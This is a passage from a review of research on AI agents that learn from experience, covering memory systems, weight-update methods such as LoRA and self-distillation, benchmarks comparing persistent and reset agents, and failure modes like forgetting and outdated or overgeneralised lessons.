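The table shows average scores over mathematics, programming, database queries and logic problems. The comparison system had no memory but generated five candidate answers for each task. Reflexion is an agent that extends ReAct by writing reflections on its failed attempts.

| Agent and model | Unaided score | Best of five | Stored corrections | Tokens in the same order (millions) |
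|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, gpt-oss-120b | 39.0 | 37.5 | 57.5 | 6.0, 9.4, 4.4 |
| Reflexion, gpt-oss-120b | 47.8 | 42.4 | 56.0 | 5.2, 10.0, 4.8 |
| ReAct, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43.0 | 40.5 | 56.0 | 5.0, 9.6, 2.9 |
| Reflexion, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 51.5 | 55.7 | 71.9 | 4.3, 8.2, 3.4 |

Stored corrections did better than generating five candidates in all four rows and used less than half as many tokens. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in three of the rows generating five candidates did worse than generating one, which suggests a problem with how the final answer was chosen. A language model chose it without access to the checker that the memory system had used to verify its corrections.

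In a fairer experiment from the same paper, Pu and colleagues let the gpt-oss agents try out alternatives with the checker on the current task, but didn't let them save anything for later. This raised the score by 7.1 points for ReAct and 3.4 for Reflexion, compared with 18.5 and 8.2 for the full system. About 60% of the improvement therefore depended on keeping corrections from earlier tasks.

Even this doesn't settle which option uses less compute overall, because the token counts leave out the training of the selector. For ReAct with gpt-oss, the memory saved 1.6 million tokens over the whole test. If preparing the selector took more than that, the system would need a longer run of similar tasks to make up the difference. A company with thousands of similar tasks a month would do so quickly, but one with a few dozen might not. The method also needs an automatic checker and a way to return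 to the situation before the mistake. Programmers usually have both, but someone negotiating with a supplier has neither.

### Changes to the weights

Lessons stored as text take up space in the context window every time the agent uses them. Training them into the weights avoids this, and in principle lets them affect everything the model does without being retrieved. The main obstacle to this kind of training is catastrophic forgetting.

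Training runs the model on an example, measures the error in its output and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The same weights contribute to many abilities, so a shift that helps with one can harm another. The original training mostly corrects this harm because its examples are mixed. If a page of chemistry makes the model slightly worse at French, the next page of French corrects it. Experience on the job is narrow, perhaps a month of questions about one database, and includes nothing to correct the harm to other abilities.

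Developers can mix old examples in with the new, which is called replay. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, object that the amount of material to repeat grows with the model's experience, and that modern models have already gone through several rounds of training that would all need repeating. Another common remedy is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Where the model has a table of weights W, the adapted model uses

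W + αBA

where B and A are two much thinner tables and α sets the strength of the change. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 (the width of the thin tables) has fewer than 33,000.

Lin and colleagues measured how much a model forgets under each approach. They taught a thousand trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights, then tested it on a separate set of general questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights and by 71% with LoRA, so using a small adapter does not do much to prevent forgetting if training keeps changing the adapter.

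Their own method changes far fewer weights at a time. It requires a model in which one layer has been replaced by a memory of a million slots, of which any piece of text uses only a few. Training on a new fact updates just the 500 slots with the highest value of

(share of slot use in the new text) × log(1,001 / (1 + number of background samples that use the slot))

The background is a thousand samples of ordinary training text. A slot that all of them use scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, and so it never changes. Slots used heavily for the new fact but rarely in the background text score highest. With this method, the model learned the new facts at least as well, and its score on the general questions fell by only 11%. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) has since added such layers to models after their original training, again with little forgetting. Both papers test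 recall of facts and retention of old abilities, but not whether an agent does its next task better.

Deciding what to train on is a separate difficulty. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model with seven billion weights short passages to learn, then asked questions about them with the passages out of sight. The model answered 32.7% correctly before any training, and only 33.5% after training directly on a passage. Their system, SEAL, has the model write its own study notes and train on those, much as people often learn a textbook by taking notes rather than rereading it word for word.

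SEAL works in two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of things that follow from it, and trains on that list through a LoRA adapter. In the outer loop, the developers have the model write several lists for each passage, test which lists lead to the best answers, and train the model to write more like those. Accuracy rose to 39.7% with the model's first lists and to 47.0% after two rounds of the outer loop, slightly higher than with lists written by the much larger GPT-4.1. Testing one list took 30 to 45 seconds because each test required training and evaluating a new version of the model.

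Zweiger and colleagues also tested recall by feeding SEAL a series of passages. Its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined as new ones came in. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that checks each proposed change for signs of forgetting and either rejects it or scales it down.

Self-distillation aims at skills, and it makes use of the fact that models already learn well from their context window. In the version by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question x and an expert's worked answer c. The student sees only the question and writes its own answer. Training then reduces

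KL( student's probabilities given x ‖ teacher's probabilities given x and c )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero when they match. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results with the two sets swapped in the formula. The student gradually learns to answer as it would have with the example in its context.

Forgetting should be milder because the training requires smaller changes. The teacher is the same model as the student, so its answers are closer than the expert's to what the student would have written. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the distance from the original model was 0.68 for the teacher and 1.26 for a model trained to copy the expert directly. Shenfeld and colleagues then taught one model to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medicine, in that order. With ordinary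 training, the model lost much of each skill once it moved on to the next, while with self-distillation it kept all three. They graded the model on new questions of each kind, so the results measure more than recall. But the lessons came from experts' worked answers, and an agent on the job would often have only its own attempts to learn from.

It is also unclear how reliably the approach prevents forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a related method, SDPO, and reported that it balanced learning a new task with keeping old abilities better than GRPO, a standard way to train models by rewarding good answers. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that SDPO caused more forgetting than GRPO and that training sometimes collapsed as errors built up in the loop between teacher and student. The first result comes from training on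 a single programming test, while Wang and colleagues studied continued training, which is closer to what an agent on the job would need. They conclude that self-distillation works when the teacher is stable and its guidance is reliable.

All these methods need a round of training for every new lesson. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, does the training in advance. It trains a second network on many documents until that network can read a new one and produce a matching LoRA adapter in less than a second. With the adapter attached, a model with two billion weights could answer questions about the document without the text in its context window. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, it reached 82.5% of the score it got with the text in context. For a 128,000-token document, the adapter needed less than 50 megabytes of extra memory during use,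 compared with over 12 gigabytes for the text itself.

Removing an adapter restores the old model exactly, because the original weights stay frozen. But the adapter for a long text is a stack of smaller adapters, one for each part of the text, so it grows with the amount of experience. An agent with years of records might have to choose which adapters to load for each task, which is the same search problem a retrieval system has. The experiments used reading tests, so they don't show whether an adapter made from an agent's work records would improve that agent's later work.

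Most of these experiments used models with one to seven billion weights, far smaller than the ones companies deploy as agents. *Internalizer* (October 2026) is an exception, producing adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. The adapted model correctly predicted the next token of a document it couldn't see 84.9% of the time when given the correct text up to that point. That was about 22 percentage points higher than without the adapter. The paper presents the system as a basis for further work and leaves measuring its accuracy on real tasks for later.

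None of these papers describes a commercial agent that updates its weights from its own work. Shenfeld and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI systems remain static after deployment. That may have changed since, and a company could train on its customers' work without publishing how, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no company was doing this by the end of 2026.

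## Working faster and producing better work

Most of the experiments so far report how much experience raised a score, but a single score may not show the kind of improvement. In the database stream by Asawa and colleagues, for example, an agent can improve by getting more answers right or by reaching the same answers with fewer queries.

Suppose a retailer has an agent forecast demand for a different product each week. With experience, the agent might produce a usable forecast in ten minutes instead of twenty, or its first forecast might be more accurate. It might also use less computation, making each forecast cheaper, or submit a more accurate final forecast. None of these gains guarantees the others. For example, the agent might produce a usable forecast sooner, but its final forecast might be no more accurate than before.

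### Half-hour research tasks

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* measured speed, first results and final results separately on machine-learning research tasks. In most of them, the agent gets a dataset and 30 minutes to build a predictive model. It can submit as many solutions as it likes but must choose one as final. The researchers scored every submission on hidden data after the run, so the agent couldn't adjust its work to those scores.

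The tasks form nine families, each a stream of three to five related tasks. Three families use artificial data and change what the agent has to predict. Three involve forecasting electricity or traffic data, two use real tables on subjects such as credit and software defects, and one requires the agent to find an equation. An agent can't just resubmit an old solution, but it may be able to reuse its methods. For example, one stream switches between hourly and 15-minute readings from electrical transformers, so the agent can reuse a forecasting program if it corrects the length of the daily cycle.

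The persistent agent kept its session and files between tasks, and the reset agent did not. Excluding the first task of each stream, when there is no experience to use, leaves 32 comparisons per agent. All scores run from 0 to 100.

To measure how quickly agents found good solutions, the paper averages the best score so far over the time budget B:

search efficiency = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ (best score found by time t) dt

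The score counts as zero until the agent has a valid solution. If an agent finds a solution worth 80 points after 6 minutes and never improves on it, its search efficiency is 64. If it needs 15 minutes to find the same solution, its search efficiency is 40, even though its final score is the same.

The table shows how much higher the persistent agent scored than the reset one.

| Agent | Minutes to first valid solution (persistent, reset) | First solution | Search efficiency | Final solution | Final score with resets |
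|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.5, 18.7 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7, 16.3 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.7, 11.1 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6.1, 8.5 | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4, 9.2 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 | 72.9 |

All five agents reached a valid solution sooner with experience and searched more efficiently, but only Sonnet 4.6 clearly improved its final results. The persistent agents' best solutions led those of the reset agents by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the budget, 15.7 points at the halfway mark, 6.5 at three quarters and 1.2 at the deadline. Without Sonnet, the average at the deadline would be slightly negative. Much of the early lead comes from tasks in which the reset agent had not yet submitted a valid solution and so counted as zero.

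Even Sonnet's final average gain came mostly from two families. It gained 41.2 points on the equations and 18.5 on one of the electricity streams, but an average of only about 1.2 across the other seven families.

The researchers repeated the comparison only for GPT-5.6-Sol and used a single pair of runs for each of the other agents. Over three repetitions, GPT-5.6-Sol's final gain varied by up to 0.75 points and its gain in search efficiency by up to 7.14. Every agent except Sonnet had a final gain within one point of zero, so whether that gain is positive or negative means little. The efficiency gains of Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.4 also barely exceed the variation in GPT-5.6-Sol's efficiency gain, if at all, while those of Kimi and Sonnet are much larger. If experience made no difference, all five efficiency gains would be positive only about one time in 32.

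### Why the head start did not last

The paper uses several controls to find out where the efficiency gains came from. One measures time from each run's first valid solution, so a run gets no credit for reaching that solution sooner. Kimi's gain then falls from 21.3 points to 1.5, and the gains of the two newer models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, become slightly negative. Only Sonnet keeps a substantial advantage, at 6.6 points. Comparing the runs over the same number of valid solutions gives similar results.

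A stricter control also subtracts the score of the first solution, leaving only the agent's later improvement. The gain is then negative for all five agents, ranging from -0.2 to -3.2 points. GPT-5.4 started higher with experience but improved by only 1.1 points after its first solution, compared with 5.3 after a reset. This control is somewhat biased against experience, because a better first solution leaves less room for improvement. Even so, it gives no sign that experience made the agents better at improving a solution.

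Extra time helped the reset agents catch up. The researchers tested GPT-5.6-Sol on one of the artificial families with budgets of 15, 30 and 60 minutes, repeating each three times. Its gains in search efficiency and final score shrank as the budget grew, but the gain in its first solution increased, possibly because longer earlier tasks had given it more experience.

An agent can also find a good solution early and then submit a worse one. On one electricity task, the persistent GPT-5.6-Sol took 4.5 minutes to find a forecast with an error of 0.545. It then kept adjusting its model to the visible data and chose a final version whose error on the hidden data was 1.049. The reset agent finished with an error of 0.523. On this task, experience raised search efficiency by 55 points and lowered the final score by 17. However, mistakes in choosing the final solution were not much more common with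 experience, so they don't explain the overall pattern.

Opus 5 learned a sensible lesson and then applied it too strictly. In the first task of one stream, it started a long series of experiments and submitted nothing before the deadline. It then wrote itself a rule to produce a valid solution within about three minutes, and it didn't miss another deadline in that stream. But on a later task it made only two valid attempts and scored 0.978 out of 1, while the reset agent made eight and scored 0.998. Heavy load on the test computer also affected this stream, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

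### Relevant notes, unrelated notes or none

The main comparison can't separate the effect of the agents' lessons from that of their old code and conversations, but a smaller experiment with four of the agents tested the lessons alone. Each task in one electricity stream began in a fresh session, and the only material from earlier work that the agent could receive was short notes it had written after previous experiments. Each note stated a finding, the evidence for it, how confident the agent was, and when the finding might not apply.

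Some runs received notes from earlier tasks in the same stream, some received notes from an unrelated stream, and some received none. The table shows the differences in points, averaged over four tasks.

| Agent | First solution, relevant minus unrelated notes | Search efficiency, relevant minus unrelated notes | Final solution, relevant minus unrelated notes | Final solution, relevant notes minus none |
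|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2.9 | +25.6 | −0.2 | +14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.9 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +5.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.6 | −15.5 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +3.9 | −27.3 | −3.2 | +0.3 |

Three of the agents produced a better first solution with relevant notes than with unrelated ones, but searched less efficiently. Sonnet's first solution was worse with relevant notes, but it searched more efficiently. The relevance of the notes made little difference to most final scores.

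Sonnet and GPT-5.4 scored much higher than in their runs without notes, but unrelated notes helped them just as much, by 14.9 and 4.8 points. Some of the unrelated notes came from other forecasting work, on currencies and weekly health figures, and may have encouraged good general habits. Alternatively, the runs without notes may have been unlucky, since each average covers only four tasks.

Individual tasks show how notes can help or hinder. On a solar power task, relevant notes suggested a method based on a repeating cycle but gave the wrong cycle length, which an agent running in Codex corrected after checking the data. Its first forecast had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for the run with unrelated notes, though the final errors were closer, at 0.41 and 0.48. On another task, relevant notes helped Sonnet produce a valid forecast in 9 minutes instead of 21. But Sonnet kept to the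 type of model recommended in the notes and finished with a larger error than in the other two conditions.

Streams of three to five half-hour tasks give a model much less experience than a job would. In a small additional test, GPT-5.4 attempted the same weather forecasting task after two, four or six earlier tasks. Its first solution was 3.6, 5.5 and 5.3 points better than in a fresh run, but its final solution was no better each time. Each condition was run only once, and six tasks is still little experience.

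### Cost and final quality in other tests

Several other tests found lower costs without an equally clear improvement in the work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent running Sonnet 4.6 that could save instructions and scripts as it worked through tasks on three business software platforms with an agent that started each task fresh.

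| Platform | Tasks | Cost per task (fresh, with saved skills) | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 330 | $0.78, $0.44 | +3.4 points |
| ERPNext | 207 | $0.46, $0.35 | +5.3 points |
| GitLab | 192 | $0.28, $0.31 | +1.6 points |

Costs fell most on one platform and success rose most on another. On GitLab, which was already very familiar to the model, the agent saved only two files and its costs rose slightly. Each task ran only once in each condition, so success-rate differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

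*REM* (2026), which tests a memory system for programming agents, found a similar pattern. Memory reduced the average time per task from 11.9 to 8.8 minutes and token use by 17%. In 297 paired runs, the agent succeeded only with memory in 20 and only without it in 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

An agent may do less work because it has learned where to look or because it has become careless. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had three models fix up to 40 problems in a software project, either in one continuous session or with a fresh session for each problem. In continuous sessions, Opus 4.6 wrote 46% fewer tokens per task and GPT-5.4 wrote 20% fewer, and their success rates fell by less than one percentage point. DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote 60% fewer, but its success rate fell from 50.4% to 44.3%. The token counts overstate the savings because a model in a continuous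 session also has to read a longer history.

Average success can also hide a loss of reliability. GPT-5.4 solved 44.5% of the problems in all three of its runs with fresh sessions, but only 36.9% with continuous sessions, although its average success rate hardly changed. A company that can't predict which tasks an agent will get right may have to check all of them, which could cost more than the tokens saved.

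Training may reduce this conflict between saving effort and doing good work. Froger and colleagues trained a smaller model on series of assistant tasks in long sessions, then tested it on the software problems. Before training, working in continuous sessions lowered its success rate by 20.2 points; after training, the drop was 6.0 points. The trained model still wrote about half as many tokens in continuous sessions as in fresh ones.

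Experience can improve finished work too. *MUSE* (2026) built a memory from one set of scientific programming tasks and used it on 140 tasks from another. The share of correct programs rose from 44.3% to 62.1%, and the share that achieved a speed-up rose from 8.6% to 25.0%. One part of the memory mainly improved speed, while another mainly improved correctness.

The benefit can also persist when agents have a longer time budget. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used AI research tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Lessons from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average final score by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017. In *MetaKernelBench* (2026), agents rewrote programs for graphics chips in a second programming language, using lessons from the first. These lessons changed their results by −19% to +29%, depending on the model and on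 which language came first. Lessons can therefore improve final work, but less consistently than they save time or cost.

### Continual Learning Exam

The agents in these tests mostly did short technical tasks. *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, covers a wider range of professional work, with tasks from 89 occupations. More than 50 specialists wrote the tasks, and each task is a series of assignments in which the later ones draw on the earlier ones.

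In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of an open-source processor design. It first identifies which later bug fixes matter for the chip. It then investigates a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design and checks the chip's security. Finally, it writes a notice to customers about bugs in chips the company has already sold.

An agent has to pass each assignment to unlock the next, and it passes only if its work meets every item on a checklist. The checklist averages 19 items for the first assignment and 37 for the fifth. The agent keeps its notes and skills through all 120 ladders, which come in a fixed order. In the version with feedback, the agent gets a diagnosis before its one revision. The diagnosis names the section of the checklist that the agent failed, but not the exact item or the right answer.

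The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments without feedback and 47.7% with it. With feedback, it completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 ladders. The median system passed the first assignment in 62.5% of ladders and the fifth in 8.3%. An AI agent did the grading, so these scores may be somewhat inaccurate. It agreed with human graders on 96.9% of checklist items, but one wrongly failed item is enough to fail an assignment.

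With feedback, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Sol passed the same share of assignments, 33.2%. Terra cost $83 for the whole exam and Sol cost $211, but Sol completed 21 ladders and Terra only 15. A company that needs whole projects finished might prefer Sol despite the higher cost.

With feedback, the median system passed the second assignment in 55% of the ladders where it had passed the first, and the fifth in 80% of those where it had passed the fourth. This rate could rise even if agents learned nothing as they climbed, because the ladders where an agent reaches the fifth assignment are mostly the ones that suit it best. The late figures also rest on a median of only 14 ladders per system.

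*Continual Learning Exam* has no matched run with resets, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the finding that experience speeds up work more than it improves the result. Its pass rates also do not measure speed, so an agent that learned to produce the same work in half the time would get the same score.

### What each kind of gain is worth

A faster first result is most valuable when someone is waiting for it or when other tasks are queued. With experience, Kimi K3 reached a valid solution in about half the time, and its first solutions were slightly better. A company that accepted the first valid solution could complete about twice as many tasks with the same agent, but one that let every task run for the full half hour would gain almost nothing. More computers would also let a company run more tasks at once, but wouldn't necessarily shorten the wait for an urgent answer.

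The value of a cheaper attempt depends on what happens when the agent fails:

expected cost per task = cost of the attempt + failure rate × cost of a failure

In the ServiceNow test by Bechard and colleagues, saved skills cut the cost of an attempt by 34 cents and the failure rate by 3.4 percentage points. The lower failure rate saves as much as the cheaper attempts when a failure costs $10 to fix. If a failure costs $5, the lower failure rate saves only 17 cents per attempt. If a failure costs $100, it saves $3.40, ten times as much as the cheaper attempts. Many mistakes in professional work cost far more than $10, so even a small improvement in final quality can be worth more than a large cut in computing costs.

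The quality of the finished work also limits which jobs an agent can take on. An agent that produces unacceptable security reviews doesn't become useful by producing them twice as fast. For work that agents already do well enough, greater speed and lower costs have the same effect as a price cut, which cheaper computing or a more efficient model may also bring. Experience could let an agent take on new work if it raised the quality of the results above the standard that customers or regulators require.

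## Forgetting, outdated beliefs and false lessons

Experience can also make an agent's work worse. An agent new to a database has to check which column holds the price. After a month it may rely on a note instead, and if the note is wrong or out of date, the agent can do worse than it would with no note. Average gains tend to hide such cases because improvements on some tasks offset declines on others.

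### Losing an earlier lesson

In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced how an agent lost the ability to answer a question about how much steam would condense in an uninsulated pipe. The agent used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and worked through a long stream of multiple-choice engineering questions, writing general rules into a list that could hold only 20. At nine points in the stream, the researchers asked it the steam question without letting it store anything from it.

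After 97 questions, the list had five rules about heat and steam, and the agent picked the right answer out of ten options. It was wrong at the next check and right at the following three. By question 582, rules about subjects such as electrical engineering had pushed out the last of the heat rules, and the agent was wrong at that check and at all three later ones. The agent also kept records of past questions, and its searches still found relevant steam problems to the end, so Dong and colleagues blame the list. One question is weak evidence, especially as the agent also got it wrong when the list had six heat rules. But its score on all 96 engineering test questions also improved early and then slipped back towards the score without memory.

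To measure such losses, Dong and colleagues go back to old tasks with later versions of the memory:

forgetting = average over earlier tasks of (best score so far − latest score)

A related measure, backward transfer, is an agent's latest score on a task minus its score when it first encountered that task. It is positive if later experience helped with old work.

An average may not show either loss. Suppose an agent spends a month on invoices, then one on contracts and one on product returns, and its employer tests it on all three kinds of work each month.

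| Time of test | Invoices | Contracts | Returns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 50 | 40 | 40 | 43 |
| After the month of invoices | 80 | 40 | 40 | 53 |
| After the month of contracts | 65 | 85 | 40 | 63 |
| After the month of returns | 45 | 75 | 90 | 70 |

The average rises at every stage. So does the score on the current month's work, which goes from 80 to 85 to 90 and is probably the only figure the employer would normally see. But the invoice score falls from 80 to 45, which is lower than before the agent had any experience. If the three kinds of work are equally common from then on, the agent is still about 27 points better than a new one. If 90% of the work is invoices and the rest is split equally, it scores 48.75, slightly less than the 49 a new agent would score.

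Dong and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real tests of eight memory methods on streams of up to six kinds of task. When the task was writing calls to software libraries, six of the eight methods raised Qwen3-8B's average score over the stream, by up to 17.5 points. But when the researchers tried the finished memories on new tasks of the same kind, only one method beat the model without memory. Memories built from mathematics problems also lowered the model's scores on physics questions.

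Forgetting generally increased as the agents made more updates, but the formula used to measure it may account for some of the increase. An agent with no memory that gets a question right half the time by chance has an expected forgetting of 0.25 after two tests. This approaches 0.5 after many tests, because each one is another chance to raise the best score. Testing an agent with no memory on the same schedule would show how much of the measured forgetting is real. Most of the experiments also used a single task order.

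A longer list would have kept the heat rules, but it would also have left more room for duplicates and contradictions. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that storing lessons outside the model only moves the trade-off between keeping old lessons and adapting to new ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, studied methods that instead train past experience into the model's weights, and found that the model's abilities progressively collapsed over several rounds.

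### Beliefs that are no longer true

An agent can also remember a lesson perfectly after it has stopped being true. In the database stream by Asawa and colleagues, for example, an agent might keep using the old price column, which still returns a price after the migration. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a personal planner that keeps enforcing a dietary restriction after the user has lifted it.

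Zhu and colleagues treat this as one of four forms of aging, their term for an agent's decline over a deployment. The agent may also lose details each time it rewrites its notes, or confuse a fact with similar ones as its memory fills up. Maintenance, such as a change of model, may remove knowledge it already had. Their test, AgingBench, simulates 50 to 200 sessions of work in six settings, including software planning and a company knowledge base. The agent answers a fixed set of questions at intervals. Over 400 runs with ten memory systems and six models, accuracy tended to fall as sessions accumulated, though the rate depended on the memory system.

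Some questions, such as what a budget was before its last change or how often it has changed, require an agent to follow the whole series of updates, not just know the current value. Accuracy on these questions collapsed as updates accumulated, even when the agent had the full history in its context window. A larger window alone would not solve the problem.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained a memory, the system lost facts it had previously kept, though memory systems that search a store of past material were almost unaffected. A company that upgrades its agent's model could therefore lose some of what the old model had learned about the job. This matters for forecasts that add the benefits of experience to those of better models.

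AgingBench measures whether an agent can still produce a fact, not whether it does its job better. An agent could lose some old details and still improve overall, as experienced employees often do.

### Lessons from too little evidence

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Opus 5 adopted the three-minute rule because it had missed a single deadline, and the rule may later have kept it from getting a better result. Models can also draw bad lessons from their successes.

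In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) picked 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. In these puzzles, the solver has to infer a rule from a few colored grids. They gave the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its written lessons after each. By the tenth pass through the set, it could solve only 53% of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the damage came from the repeated rewriting.

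Zhang, Lin and colleagues got a better idea of the size of the effect from a larger repeat, using 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten runs without memory. Its average success rate on them was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one rewriting pass and 38.5% after ten passes.

They identify several causes. The model sometimes combines experiences that have little in common. It may also drop the condition under which a lesson holds. In the database example, it might note that prices are in cents but not that this applies only to electronics. If recent tasks were all alike, its lessons may fit those tasks too closely. Early errors can then affect every later rewrite, because the model starts from its existing notes.

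More experience can lower an agent's performance. On simulated shopping tasks, an agent scored 0.20 without memory, 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples, and 0.20 again with lessons from 128 examples. Giving the agent the original records instead of lessons avoided this decline.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also let programming agents inspect, revise and delete their own notes over 400 steps of the puzzle stream. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

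| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Comparing the last score with the best one exaggerates the decline, because the best of several noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. Even so, all four models would have shown a gain if testing had stopped at the peak, but by step 400 only Sonnet 5 still had one.

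Letting agents keep original records can limit the damage. In another experiment, agents that could keep a record, delete it or turn it into a lesson mostly kept the originals, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to write lessons every time. The drawback is that the records keep growing, as any full history does. Developers can also test each change before accepting it. Wang (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, found that successive improvements to an agent built on one another only when the procedure also guarded against regressions, or failures on tasks the agent could previously do.

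### Repeating a mistake

If an agent stores a wrong result as a fact, good recall makes things worse. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a test in which this can easily happen. In one task, the agent buys a camera body in the first session and has to find a lens that fits it in the second. If it bought the wrong body and correctly remembers which one, it will choose a lens for the wrong camera.

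MemoryArena has more than 700 such tasks. Agents shop for sets of six products, plan trips for groups whose members join one by one, search the web under a growing list of conditions, and work through derivations from mathematics and physics papers. Every method that He and colleagues tested succeeded less often at later steps. They attribute part of the decline on long tasks to early mistakes that stay in the context window and affect later decisions. In Wei and colleagues' experiment with household chores, storing failed attempts cut one agent's success rate by more than half, which suggests that earlier mistakes can also affect later tasks that don't depend on them.

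### Recalling a fact and using it

Agents that scored close to the maximum on recall tests such as LoCoMo did poorly on MemoryArena. Their average success rate ranged from 12% to 23%, depending on the model and memory system, and on the group-trip tasks every agent's rate rounded to zero. The models date from late 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher.

With its full history in context, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 79% of individual purchases right but only 12% of complete sets. Part of the gap arises because every purchase in a set must be right. Six independent purchases, each with a 79% chance of success, would all be right 24% of the time, and a success rate that falls from step to step would lower that figure. The tasks are also difficult in themselves, since each traveler's itinerary has 30 slots to fill. The scores therefore combine failures of memory and planning.

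Zhu and colleagues separate these causes by asking the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent searches its own notes. In the second, the software gives it every stored note relevant to the question. In the third, it receives the relevant passages from the original history. If its accuracy were 40%, 55% and 85% respectively, better search could add about 15 points and better note-taking another 30. In the remaining 15% of cases, the agent would have answered wrongly despite having the relevant passages.

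*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) records a case in which an agent didn't use a rule it had saved. In an early session, the agent learned that outside observers could appear in summaries of a meeting but must not receive the source note. Later, a user asked it to share a note with "the people who should receive it". The agent sent the note to all four participants, including Maya Ross, an outside observer, without consulting the rule.

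PAST-Bench, released in August 2026, has 204 episodes across 26 scenarios. Each episode starts in a fresh session, so an agent can carry over only what it has saved. Xue and colleagues ran the later episodes with and without access to saved material. They tested seven models in Hermes, an open-source harness, and all seven scored 0.13 to 0.24 higher with the saved material, on a scale from 0 to 1.

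| What the agent has to do | Gain from saved material, lowest to highest of seven models |
|---|---|
| Remember a fact or preference | +0.23 to +0.37 |
| Replace outdated information | +0.12 to +0.36 |
| Reuse a procedure | +0.03 to +0.19 |
| Consult stored evidence at the right moment | +0.05 to +0.11 |

The last row is the clearest evidence that an agent may not use information even when it is stored. In those scenarios, the researchers had already put the information the agent needed in the store, so it only had to look it up before acting. The results for outdated information are more encouraging. GLM-5.1 scored 0.90 on those tasks with memory and 0.53 without, so agents can replace old beliefs when someone tells them plainly what has changed. But the scenarios are artificial and much shorter than a real deployment.

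The harness made a large difference. With the same model (MiniMax-M2.7), the Hermes and nanobot harnesses each gained 0.13, while a third, Agent-Zero, lost 0.08. On tasks that required remembering a fact, Agent-Zero scored 0.27 lower with its memory than without it.

Xue and colleagues also check whether a gain came about in the expected way. They use each agent's records to score whether it saved the right material, retrieved it and answered correctly, and replaced outdated entries. The score also reflects how well the agent did on more distant tasks and how little irrelevant material it saved. Hermes scored 0.64 and nanobot 0.57, although their gains were equal. A high score shows that the agent took the expected steps, but not that the saved entry caused the gain. For stronger evidence, Xue and colleagues suggest deleting or altering an entry and checking whether the agent's behavior changes.

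Task success can be equally misleading about memory. *MEMPROBE* tests how much of the information a system should have about its user can be recovered from the system's memory. The paper reports that agents completed nearly all their tasks even without memory, while the recovery score was only about 0.6.

### What to ask of a claim that an agent improves with use

A forecaster should first compare the agent's current performance on its earliest kinds of work with that of a stateless run of the same system. A rising average or a high score on this month's tasks doesn't show whether the agent still does better on that early work. The date of the last test also matters, because three of the four agents in the puzzle stream had lost their gains by step 400.

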